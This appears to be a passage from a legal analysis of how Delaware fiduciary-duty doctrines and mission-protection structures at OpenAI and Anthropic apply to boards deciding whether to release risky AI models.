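The claim that the board had no monitoring system depends mostly on what happened before the vote. The claim would fail if the directors had a safety committee and regular reports. If they discussed safety only when management wanted to launch something, the stockholder could compare them to Boeing's directors before the crashes. The unheard objection would help the stockholder by suggesting that safety staff had no route to the board. But the stockholder must show that the directors utterly failed to set up a system, and the directors' review of the test results makes that difficult.

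The slides showed the directors that the model's true success rate could be above 50%, but an ambiguous number is not a clear warning. The release also did not plainly break the law, because the measured rate was below the published threshold. This conclusion would be different if the framework required the company to treat borderline results as having crossed the threshold, as OpenAI has sometimes done in practice.

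Changing only a few facts would produce a claim that could survive. Suppose the model scores 56%, so even the bottom of the range is above the threshold. The company's chief lawyer tells the directors that releasing it without extra safeguards would breach the framework and therefore SB 53. They leave the framework unchanged and approve the release anyway to keep up with the rival. The stockholder could then allege that the directors knowingly broke the law for profit, and the best evidence would be the minutes, which protected the directors in the overruled version.

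On the original facts, the chief executive faces a greater risk of liability. Officers must report red flags in their area to the board, and the emails prove that the chief executive knew about the head of safety's request. The stockholder would still have to show bad faith. An email saying that the board would delay the launch if it found out might be enough, but a chief executive who honestly thought the extra tests were routine would have a good defense.

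The directors' duty continues after the launch. Suppose that a week later, and a month before the attack on the hospitals, safety staff tell the board that criminals are already using the model to break into smaller clinics. These break-ins closely resemble the later attack, but the criminals, not the company, are committing them. If the directors did nothing, a court that accepted signs of approaching "corporate trauma" as red flags could let a claim proceed. A court that required signs of lawbreaking by the company itself would probably dismiss the claim, unless the company had promised in its framework to restrict a model after such reports.

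## Enhanced scrutiny: the stricter test for takeovers and sales, and whether it could reach a model release

Unlike the business judgment rule and *Caremark*, enhanced scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the directors, who must show that they informed themselves, acted for proper reasons and made a reasonable decision. Delaware judges apply it when a board resists a takeover, sells control of the company or interferes with a stockholder vote. No Delaware court appears to have applied it to a decision about a product. If one did, the directors in the invented case would have to defend their 40-minute call on its merits.

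### Resisting a takeover

The test comes from *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). Mesa owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal and offered $54 a share in cash for roughly another 37%. It planned to pay the remaining stockholders in risky debt nominally worth the same amount. Stockholders therefore had a reason to sell quickly even if they thought $54 was too low, because those who held out would get the debt. Two investment banks told Unocal's board that the price was inadequate. The board responded by offering to buy back stock from everyone except Mesa, paying with debt valued at $72 a share.

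Directors who fight a takeover may be protecting their own positions, a danger the Delaware Supreme Court called an "omnipresent specter". The court did not want to forbid all resistance, since a bad offer can hurt stockholders. It decided that directors would have the protection of the business judgment rule only if they first proved two things:

- After a reasonable investigation in good faith, they had reasonable grounds to believe that the bid threatened the company.
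- Their response was reasonable in relation to that threat.

Unocal's directors succeeded on both points. Most of them were outsiders, which strengthened their case.

The second requirement leaves directors room to choose among defenses. In *Unitrin v. American General* (1995), an insurance company facing an unwanted offer adopted a poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive, and also began buying back its own shares. The Court of Chancery blocked the buyback as unnecessary because the pill already protected the company. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back. It held that a defense is unlawful if it forces stockholders into a particular choice or makes a takeover practically impossible. Any other defense need only fall within a "range of reasonableness", and a judge should uphold one that does, even if the judge would have chosen a milder defense.

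### Selling control

A board that agrees to sell the company faces different temptations. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the cosmetics company Revlon first resisted the investor Ronald Perelman, then agreed to sell itself to a rival bidder, Forstmann Little. The board gave Forstmann an option to buy two Revlon businesses at a low price if another bidder won, which would have discouraged further bids. In return, Forstmann promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued earlier, whose holders had been threatening to sue the directors.

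In *Revlon*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors had changed "from defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers" whose job was to get stockholders the best price. They could not accept a worse deal to placate noteholders. In *Unocal*, the court had allowed boards to consider a bid's effects on employees, customers and perhaps the wider community. Under *Revlon*, a board defending its company may consider those groups only if doing so also benefits stockholders, and a board selling the company may not accept a lower price for their sake.

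*Paramount v. QVC* (1994) clarified when these duties arise. Paramount had agreed to merge with Viacom, which Sumner Redstone controlled, and its board rejected an offer from QVC worth over $1 billion more. The court applied enhanced scrutiny, even though Paramount did not plan to break itself up, because its shares were widely held and Redstone would control the combined company. The public stockholders would lose their chance to sell control at a premium. A sale for cash also triggers the test. A merger paid for in stock usually does not if no one person or group controls the combined company.

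Under *QVC*, a judge examines the directors' process, including the information they used, and then whether their decision was reasonable in the circumstances. The judge looks for "a reasonable decision, not a perfect decision", but still reviews it more closely than the business judgment rule allows.

For an ordinary AI developer, *Revlon* could work against safety. Suppose two companies offer to buy the developer for cash, and the lower bidder has a much better safety record. The board could prefer the lower bidder if the higher bid might collapse, but it would struggle to justify accepting less money only because the buyer would handle the models more carefully.

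### Later limits

The Delaware Supreme Court has since made it harder to recover damages from directors for breaching these duties. In *Lyondell v. Ryan* (2009), the directors of a chemical company negotiated and approved a $13 billion cash sale in less than a week without looking for other buyers. The company's charter contained the usual exculpation clause, so the stockholders needed to prove disloyalty to recover damages. The court held that directors would be disloyal "only if they knowingly and completely failed to undertake their responsibilities". The Lyondell directors had done some work on the sale, so they did not owe damages, even if a more careful board would have done better.

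*C&J Energy* (2014) limited what judges can demand before a sale closes. The Court of Chancery had ordered an oilfield services company to spend 30 days looking for a better offer. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that *Revlon* does not require an auction every time and that directors can test a price passively, by leaving other bidders a realistic opportunity to come forward after the company announces the deal.

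A stockholder vote can end a case. Under *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), directors receive an "irrebuttable presumption of the business judgment rule" if disinterested stockholders approve a deal in a fully informed, uncoerced vote, as quoted in A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds That Corwin Cleansing Does Not Apply*. The Court of Chancery recently dismissed a suit over the $4.4 billion sale of the software company Alteryx because stockholders had voted overwhelmingly for it, according to Law360's *Alteryx Stockholders' 'Cleansing' Vote Dooms $4.4B Sale Suit*. Stockholders do not vote on product launches, so a board could not readily protect a model release this way.

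*Corwin* matters less when stockholders want an injunction. *In re Edgio*, a 2023 Delaware opinion, concerned a company that had given an investor a 35% stake in exchange for a business. The investor had accepted limits on voting and selling its shares, including a ban on transfers to any of 50 prominent activist investors. Other stockholders argued that the directors wanted these terms to entrench themselves. The court applied enhanced scrutiny to the claim at the pleading stage even though stockholders had approved issuing the shares. According to Sidley's *Chancery Cancels Corwin for Post-Close Claims for Injunctive Relief*, the judge read *Corwin* as covering only claims for damages after a deal closes.

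*Coster v. UIP* (2023) concerned stockholder voting. Two people each owned half of UIP, a real estate company, and could not agree on its directors. One asked a court to appoint a custodian. The board then issued a one-third stake to a longtime employee, which ended the deadlock and the need for a custodian. Earlier cases had set separate tests for directors who interfere with voting. The Delaware Supreme Court wrote that judges could fold those tests "into Unocal review", according to CCH's survey of the year's cases. A board that interferes with voting must now show that it faced a real threat to an important corporate interest, that its motives were not selfish, and that its response was reasonable and did not force or prevent a particular outcome of the vote. UIP's board met this test, partly because a custodian could have endangered the company's contracts.

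### Why Delaware has a middle standard

Vice Chancellor Laster gave the fullest explanation of this standard in two cases about other matters, *Reis v. Hazelett* (2011) and *Trados*. He wrote in *Trados* that some recurring situations can "subtly undermine the decisions of even independent and disinterested directors". In these situations, the directors have no conflict serious enough for entire fairness review, but a judge cannot comfortably defer to them either. He wrote in *Reis* that a reasonableness test lets a court correct unfair conduct by directors who sincerely believed they were acting properly. Under *Caremark*, by contrast, sincerity is a nearly complete defense.

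The pressure can be ordinary. In a 2023 case about the sale of Columbia Pipeline, the Court of Chancery found that two executives favored a deal partly because they wanted to retire soon with generous benefits. They owned stock and would gain from a higher price, but they also wanted the sale to happen by a certain time.

Delaware judges have also looked closely at independent directors in cases that don't involve takeovers or voting. A board sometimes appoints a committee to decide whether a derivative suit against other directors should continue. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a committee that wants to end the suit must prove its independence, good faith and reasonable investigation, and the judge may then assess independently whether the suit should end. The Delaware Supreme Court worried that directors would sympathize with colleagues whose position they might one day share.

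### The case for reviewing releases this way

No scholar appears to have proposed extending *Unocal* or *Revlon* to model releases. Anyone arguing for it would do best to start with Laster's explanation and try to show that release decisions involve the same kind of subtle pressure.

Competition would be the first example, because directors who know that a rival will launch in ten days have a reason to read an ambiguous test result favorably. AI companies acknowledge this pressure, and both OpenAI and Anthropic make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. Directors may believe they are judging the danger independently when they are really judging how much a finding of danger would hurt the company.

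Pay in stock options adds to the pressure, because an option gains value as the share price rises but can never be worth less than zero. Its holder may therefore gain more from a gamble than an ordinary stockholder would. This matters most shortly before a public offering or a large sale of employees' shares, when a successful launch could raise the price at which insiders sell. But a court might not regard an ordinary option grant as a disabling conflict, even if it affected a director's view of a delay.

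Founders can also influence directors who meet every formal test of independence. A director may owe a board seat to a founder with a majority of the votes, or admire the founder's past successes too much to press an objection. If the founder has publicly promised a launch, a director who votes to delay it embarrasses the person who can remove them.

A court could identify these situations fairly easily by using the developers' own capability thresholds. It might apply enhanced scrutiny only when a board releases a model that has crossed a published threshold, or whose tests cannot rule that out. This would exclude most product launches. Directors would also know from the test report, before they vote, that a judge might later examine their reasons.

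This argument is worth taking seriously because it addresses a real gap. The directors in the invented case have no obvious conflict of interest and do not act in bad faith, but the launch date plainly affects their decision. Under the business judgment rule, a court would hardly examine that effect.

### Why a court would probably refuse

Stockholders can discipline directors by selling control to a new owner, voting for a different board or suing. Delaware judges can leave ordinary business decisions to directors partly because stockholders have these powers. The established uses of enhanced scrutiny, in *Unocal*, *Revlon*, *Coster* and *Zapata*, all concern decisions that could weaken one of these powers or affect the terms on which stockholders give it up. A careless model release leaves all of them intact, so stockholders who dislike it can still vote against the directors or sell their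 shares.

A more serious difficulty is that the pressure to release a model mostly favors stockholders. Enhanced scrutiny protects stockholders when their interests conflict with those of the people running the company. In a takeover fight, a director may want to keep a job that stockholders would be better off ending. In a sale, an executive may prefer the buyer that offers the best new position. But when a board hurries a model to market to beat a rival, it is generally trying to make money for stockholders. The people most likely to lose are outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with the model. Enhanced scrutiny would be an odd way to protect them, because a judge would ask whether the board had served stockholders reasonably.

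There are two exceptions. Stockholders lose money too if a disaster ruins the company, and insiders who plan to sell soon may care less about that risk than long-term holders do. But if directors rush a launch so that they can sell their own shares at a high price, a stockholder can already allege a conflict of interest and ask for entire fairness review, without a new use of *Unocal*. Investors with diversified portfolios may also own the hospitals and banks that an attack would damage. They would have to persuade the court that directors owe stockholders a duty to protect their investments in other companies, which is a much larger change to the law than stricter review of a launch.

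The proposed trigger would also extend the test further than its supporters might hope. Drug companies race to finish trials, carmakers hurry new models into production, and nearly every large company pays its executives partly in stock. If those pressures justify enhanced scrutiny for AI, lawyers for stockholders in other companies will ask why they do not justify it for a drug or an airliner. Vice Chancellor Zurn treated Boeing's production targets as business decisions despite the earlier crashes. A rule based on published thresholds avoids some of this problem, but it gives developers a reason to publish vaguer or higher thresholds.

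Recent history also makes an extension unlikely. *Corporate boards' loss of faith in Delaware's elusive new 'good faith' contrivance* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) lists several Chancery decisions that the legislature or the state's Supreme Court has since undone. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery struck down most of a stockholder agreement at the investment bank Moelis. The legislature authorized such agreements four months later, and the Supreme Court eventually reversed the ruling. The Supreme Court also reversed a judgment of nearly $200 million against TC Energy, the buyer in the Columbia Pipeline case. Sonnenfeld and Tian are critics of the Court of Chancery, but this record would still give a judge there good reason to expect a similar reaction to a new doctrine that subjected product launches to closer review.

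### The invented release under *Unocal*

If a Delaware judge applied *Unocal* to the invented release anyway, the judge would first have to decide what the "threat" was. The directors would point to the rival's launch, which they were responding to. The stockholder would point to the model itself and argue that the board should have investigated the danger of a cyberattack and responded with suitable safeguards. *Unocal* gives no guidance on which threat to use, because in a takeover the bidder is the only possible threat.

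The table uses the directors' version, which follows the original test more closely.

| What the directors must prove | If the board never heard the objection | If the board overruled the objection |
|---|---|---|
| After a reasonable investigation, they had good grounds to think the rival's launch threatened the company | Doubtful. The slides gave the launch date but no estimate of lost sales. | Still uncertain. They investigated the test results, but they would also need evidence about the rival. |
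| Releasing the model without extra safeguards was a reasonable response | Difficult. Nobody told them that the safety staff wanted more time, and they did not ask. | More likely. They considered waiting, took outside advice and recorded why they decided against it. |

Even in the second version, the directors would have to explain why they did not choose something between a full release and a four-week delay. They could have offered the model only to selected customers while the tests continued, or released it with temporary limits on cybersecurity tasks. Under *Unitrin*, they would have to show only that a full release was a reasonable option, not that it was the best one. Reasonableness would be harder to show if the record never mentioned the alternatives.

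If the judge used the stockholder's version, the most important fact would be that the model's true success rate could be above the threshold. A board with good reason to think the rate was below the threshold could defend a modest response to the danger. But these directors added no safeguards, so they would need expert evidence that the remaining uncertainty was acceptable. The judge would then be assessing the quality of a cyberattack evaluation, which is a very different task from comparing two bids.

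Enhanced scrutiny would have its main practical effect early in the case. Under the business judgment rule, the stockholder's complaint would probably fail at the first hearing, but enhanced scrutiny would require the directors to prove that they acted reasonably, which often takes documents and testimony. A stockholder seeking to delay the release would also have a better argument for an injunction.

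Damages would hardly change, because an exculpation clause protects directors in the same way under every standard of review.

Enhanced scrutiny could also make it legally riskier for a board to delay a release. If a borderline test result triggered enhanced scrutiny, a stockholder might use it to challenge a board that held the model back. The directors would have to prove that their fear of misuse was reasonable and that a four-week delay was proportionate, whereas the business judgment rule would have protected almost any rational explanation. A court could apply the stricter test only to decisions to release, on the theory that competition pushes directors toward release. But a director could also delay a model for improper reasons, such as an investment in a competitor, and judges would need to explain why only the pressure to release triggered the stricter test.

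### Control of AI companies

Enhanced scrutiny already applies to AI companies when someone tries to buy them. Hostile takeovers of frontier developers are unlikely, though, because insiders hold so many votes at several of them. Mark Zuckerberg could refuse to sell control of Meta, and Anthropic's voting structure would defeat a hostile bidder. In February 2025 Elon Musk led a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and its board rejected it. *Unocal* fit even that bid awkwardly, because it protects stockholders and a nonprofit has none.

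*Edgio* may be more relevant. AI developers raise large sums from investors, often with detailed agreements about what those investors may do with their shares. If a Delaware developer gave an investor a large stake on condition that the investor always vote for the board's candidates, other stockholders could argue that the directors were entrenching themselves. A judge could then examine whether the condition was a reasonable response to a real threat. The directors might say they were protecting the company's safety policies from investors who would abandon them. That could be a legitimate aim, but the directors would have to show evidence of the threat and explain why a less restrictive agreement would not have been enough.

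Two disputes in 2026 concerned plans that would let founders sell stock without losing control. Cloudflare's plan would have let its two founders keep control with holdings as low as 2%, according to the lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare's Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). They could have sold about $3.6 billion in new Class C shares without reducing their voting power. Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan* reports that Cloudflare defended the plan as a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged.

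Laster based his October decision to block the plan on a statute about conflicts of interest, not on the established tests for takeovers and sales. The legislature had passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025. For most transactions involving a controlling stockholder, the law bars injunctions and damages for breach of fiduciary duty if an informed committee with at least two disinterested directors approves or recommends the transaction in good faith. Approval by a majority of the disinterested minority stockholders has the same effect, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The Forum's *Navigating the Post-SB 21 World of Conflict Transactions* (2025) explains that such a committee's approval or recommendation can protect a deal from entire fairness review. The law has survived a constitutional challenge.

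*Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) recounts that Laster found Cloudflare's committee independent and not negligent. He noted "all the outward signs of diligent and careful effort" in his 142-page opinion, but doubted that the committee had acted in good faith. He inferred from evidence that included the directors' use of the messaging app Signal and the chief executive's temper that the committee might have had a "controlled mindset" and served the founders instead of bargaining with them.

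Sonnenfeld and Tian object that Delaware law defines bad faith as knowing misconduct, which Signal messages and a bad temper are not. They disclose that the committee had hired them to present their research on companies with unequal voting rights, though they say they took no position on Cloudflare's plan. Their objection has some force, since bad faith has traditionally been hard to prove. But if the directors knew that they were serving the founders at the company's expense, that would fit the Delaware Supreme Court's description of bad faith in the Disney case, which included intentionally acting for a purpose other than the company's interests. The disagreement is over whether the evidence supports the inference that they knew.

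Cloudflare has asked the Delaware Supreme Court for an expedited ruling (Cedar News, *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring*, 2026). Law professor Anat Alon-Beck thinks the case could decide whether plans that entrench founders remain subject to traditional judicial oversight (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Alon-Beck said Cloudflare stock case points to corporate overhaul's blind spots*, 2026). Even if Cloudflare lost, the case would be a poor precedent for reviewing model releases, because Cloudflare's founders were on the other side of a transaction with their own company, and a founder who merely wants a model launched usually is not.

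The dispute at Meta, a frontier developer, is similar. Under Meta's plan, every stockholder would receive one nonvoting Class C share for each share they own. Zuckerberg, who controls 60.6% of the votes, could then sell about $23.8 billion in stock at once and keep majority control, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). Stockholders sued on October 27. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the special committee by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares and to leave California, which was considering a wealth tax. They also claim that the committee's three members lacked independence.

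The committee resisted at first. Dina writes that Zuckerberg asked in August for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, along with a pay package, and that the committee called the request "excessive". This could support Meta's defense that the committee bargained properly, but the stockholders describe the negotiations in their complaint because they think the final terms show that Zuckerberg prevailed.

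Meta says that it needs the new shares to help pay for AI infrastructure, and that its whole board approved the plan on the committee's recommendation (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta (NASDAQ*). It could also use the shares to buy companies and recruit AI researchers without diluting Zuckerberg's control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). The company has agreed not to issue them while the litigation continues. The trial is due in April 2027 and replaces a hearing planned for January (Dobler, 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*).

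As far as is known, the court has not decided which standard applies to Meta's plan. Because Zuckerberg is a controlling stockholder, the parties will probably argue first about whether the committee satisfied SB 21, as happened in Cloudflare's case. If it did not, Meta may have to prove that the plan was entirely fair. Because SB 21 preserves a court's power to block devices designed to prevent a change of control, the stockholders might also argue that the plan entrenches Zuckerberg and should receive enhanced scrutiny.

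Both cases could affect a founder's incentives to release a model, though neither is about model safety. A founder who owns a large share of the company loses a great deal if a reckless launch destroys its value. If the founder sells most of that stake but keeps voting control, they can still choose the directors, while other stockholders bear more of the loss.

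## Whose losses count: stockholders, the public and the company's stated mission

Delaware directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. If criminals use a released model to shut down a hospital, a court reviewing the board's decision would count the patients' injuries only as far as they cost the company money. Stricter review would not change this, because even entire fairness, the strictest standard, protects only the company and its stockholders. Directors of public benefit corporations have a wider duty, and OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that its directors will ignore profit in decisions about safety.

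### *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to widen directors' duties by pointing out that most stockholders own shares in many companies. Diversified institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023, and their returns depend mainly on the economy as a whole. McRitchie argued that a board serving such investors should not raise Meta's profits in ways that harm other businesses. He also claimed that Meta's leaders had a conflict of interest because so much of their wealth was in Meta stock. Mark Zuckerberg alone held about $67.6 billion of it. On this theory, the leaders would have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

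The defendants in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* agreed that they ran Meta for the sake of its own value, and said that Delaware law required them to. Laster (2024) accepted this and dismissed the case. He wrote that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation, a point "so basic that no Delaware decisions have felt the need to say it". Many Delaware Supreme Court rulings assume it, so a Chancery judge could not have adopted McRitchie's contrary view even if he had liked it.

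Laster did not deny the problem McRitchie had identified. A factory that switches to a cheaper, dirtier process keeps all the savings, while its neighbors suffer most of the pollution. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the business. Laster listed the usual legal remedies: prohibiting the activity, taxing it or subsidizing alternatives. He doubted that changing directors' duties would work better, partly because judges would have to decide whether a board had proved that its actions did not harm the economy.

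He also pointed out that a company can write a duty to diversified investors into its charter. A cautious AI developer might do so, but the developers whose boards most need the constraint are the least likely to accept it voluntarily. Even if every developer adopted McRitchie's rule, it would protect only shareholders, and only their investments.

### A release that pays for stockholders but not for society

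Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion. Releasing a model early would earn it $2 billion but carry a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, because stockholders do not have to pay its debts.

| | The company's stockholders | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $10 trillion |
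| Expected loss, at a 0.1% chance | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected result | Gain of $1.5 billion | Loss of $8 billion |

The table leaves out what customers gain from having the model sooner, which could be large. Unless those gains exceed $8 billion, the release is a bad bet for society even though it is a good one for stockholders.

A loyal board could approve the release. The directors could read a careful estimate of the $10 trillion, discuss it for a week and record in the minutes that the company would bear only a twentieth of the damage. They would then have met their duty of care unusually well, and the business judgment rule would protect them as long as the release broke no law.

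Early release is worthwhile for stockholders if the chance of disaster is below 0.4%, but for society only if it is below 0.02%. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of an unprecedented disaster to within a factor of 20, so directors could honestly settle on a figure between those thresholds. The same uncertainty protects a cautious board, because directors who thought the chance might be 0.5% could refuse early release for the stockholders' sake alone.

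McRitchie's theory would produce a different answer. If an investor owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, and $4 trillion of the damage would fall on listed companies, early release gives that investor an expected gain of $20 million and an expected loss of $40 million. Delaware law counts only the effect on the investor's shares in the developer, which is an expected net gain of $15 million.

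Stockholders' expected loss is smaller than society's only when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Higher damages for victims would not close that gap, since the company could not pay them. If the worst case were $300 billion and the company had to pay all of it, stockholders would face the same expected loss as society, and directors who cared only about stockholders would have good reason to be careful.

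### What a public benefit corporation changes

Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that it serves humanity in the long run.

In the $500 billion example, such a board could turn down the $2 billion and record that it did so to protect the public. An ordinary board would have to explain how the refusal helped stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant because ordinary directors already have so much freedom. That view underrates the difference in cases like this one, where the precaution probably does cost stockholders money.

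The form does much less to prevent a release. Under section 365, directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A director who voted for early release could probably meet that test by saying either that a rival was about to launch a similar model anyway or that this one would speed up medical research. The statute also limits damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance the three interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for purposes of exculpation.

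Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires them to own a minimum stake, individually or together. The minimum is 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, going public would reduce the minimum from $10 billion to $2 million. Anthropic's planned listing could therefore let many more investors sue, including foundations and pension funds that care about safety. But most people who own $2 million of a developer's stock would benefit from the early release and have little reason to challenge it.

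These provisions are almost untested. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, advocates, an academic and a former OpenAI employee, wrote in May 2025 that no reported case had enforced a company's public benefit under the Delaware law. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) adds that the state's courts have not defined what balancing requires.

Directors owe members of the public no duty merely because the company affects them or promises to benefit them, so the public cannot sue under section 365. Without this rule, anyone could sue a company whose stated beneficiary is humanity, some to slow a release and others to speed it up. But the rule leaves enforcement to stockholders, who profit when the company neglects its mission.

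An attorney general's power is less clear. Latsonas thinks Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue a public benefit corporation that abandoned its purpose. Not For Private Gain says attorneys general have no direct authority over a board that puts profit first, unless the board commits a crime. This narrower view fits section 367 better, since the minimum stake applies to any suit to enforce the balancing requirement. Attorneys general have much more power over nonprofits, and OpenAI's parent is still a nonprofit.

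### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, supervises charitable assets in that state. Both attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to object to its 2025 restructuring.

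The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI includes these terms:

- On safety and security issues, the operating company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an effective right to approve the operating company's actions on safety and security.
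- The committee can halt a release even if the model is below the company's capability thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the operating company, but may attend its board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get.

Under these terms, OpenAI's directors could not count the $2 billion as a benefit to stockholders. They would have to conclude that releasing the model early advanced the mission enough to justify an expected loss of $10 billion. The committee could still halt the release of a model that succeeded in 47% of simulated attacks, just under a 50% threshold.

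Profit could still enter the discussion indirectly. Directors might reason that OpenAI can fulfill its mission only if it stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes money. The rule's scope is also unclear. A launch is both a commercial and a safety decision, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out in a later review that OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security".

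Latsonas doubts that a duty to humanity can bind anyone, because it is so broad. The rule against considering stockholders' interests is easier to apply. A judge could read the board's minutes to see whether the directors had weighed a safety precaution against lost revenue, without having to decide what benefits humanity.

California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court. The document sets no penalty, so the court would have to decide on a remedy. Delaware's attorney general could sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duties to the charity. The nonprofit can remove the operating company's directors, and it holds roughly a quarter of the shares, far more than the minimum needed to sue. Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum and probably could not sue under it.

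The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since come from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

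Not For Private Gain welcomed this testimony but doubts that the committee has the resources for its job. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. It is also not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier security failures that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. The campaign suggests that the incident may show a breach of the mission-only rule, but the incident alone does not establish one, because directors can consider only the mission and still misjudge a danger or never hear about it.

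In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gave the nonprofit a second director who does not also sit on the operating company's board. The other nine sit on both, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. If the operating company broke its promises, most of the people responsible for stopping it would also be its directors.

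### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, tried to enforce its original mission himself. He accused OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by building a for-profit business. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony, including Kolter's.

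On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, Fortune (2026) reported. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

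The result therefore neither approves OpenAI's restructuring nor establishes that a founder or donor who sued in time could challenge it. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Delaware does not let donors sue a nonprofit's directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Musk's position illustrates one reason to limit such suits. He owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away its employees to build that company.

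### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to serve the same public benefit as the company and has no named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected that purpose. The trustees choose their own successors.

Anthropic's registration statement, filed on October 26, 2026, creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the others divide control. The trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost every other question, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

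Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. The trust would run the company once enough founders had left. He sees the trust as a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety in particular.

The table compares the two companies with an ordinary corporation.

| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
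|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | Stockholders | The nonprofit parent | The trust elects most of them |
| What directors weigh in a safety decision | Long-term value for stockholders | Only the mission | Stockholders' returns, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Whether stockholders can remove the mission's guardians | There are none | No | Yes, by a large enough majority |
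| Who can sue over the mission | Nobody, unless the charter sets one | The attorneys general, the nonprofit and large stockholders | Stockholders with the minimum stake |

Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes this as odd, because stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed something dangerous and profitable.

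The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any votes. In the early-release example, a founder who had done this would gain much less from the $2 billion but would also lose much less if the company collapsed. The decision would then depend less on money and more on the founders' own views about the danger.

### Whether the mission's guardians do too little or too much

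The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call a company's gradual retreat from its social aims "amoral drift". In their model, a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a premium and make it dirty. Each stockholder owns too few shares to affect the outcome, so even those who prefer a clean company accept the offer. Managers who want to keep their jobs make the company dirty before a bidder can. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by giving ordinary stockholders very little power.

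*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this protects them against the wrong people, and that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", its term for indispensable employees and suppliers who also own a share of a developer's future profits. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire the staff. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board gave way within days. The employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale completed three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

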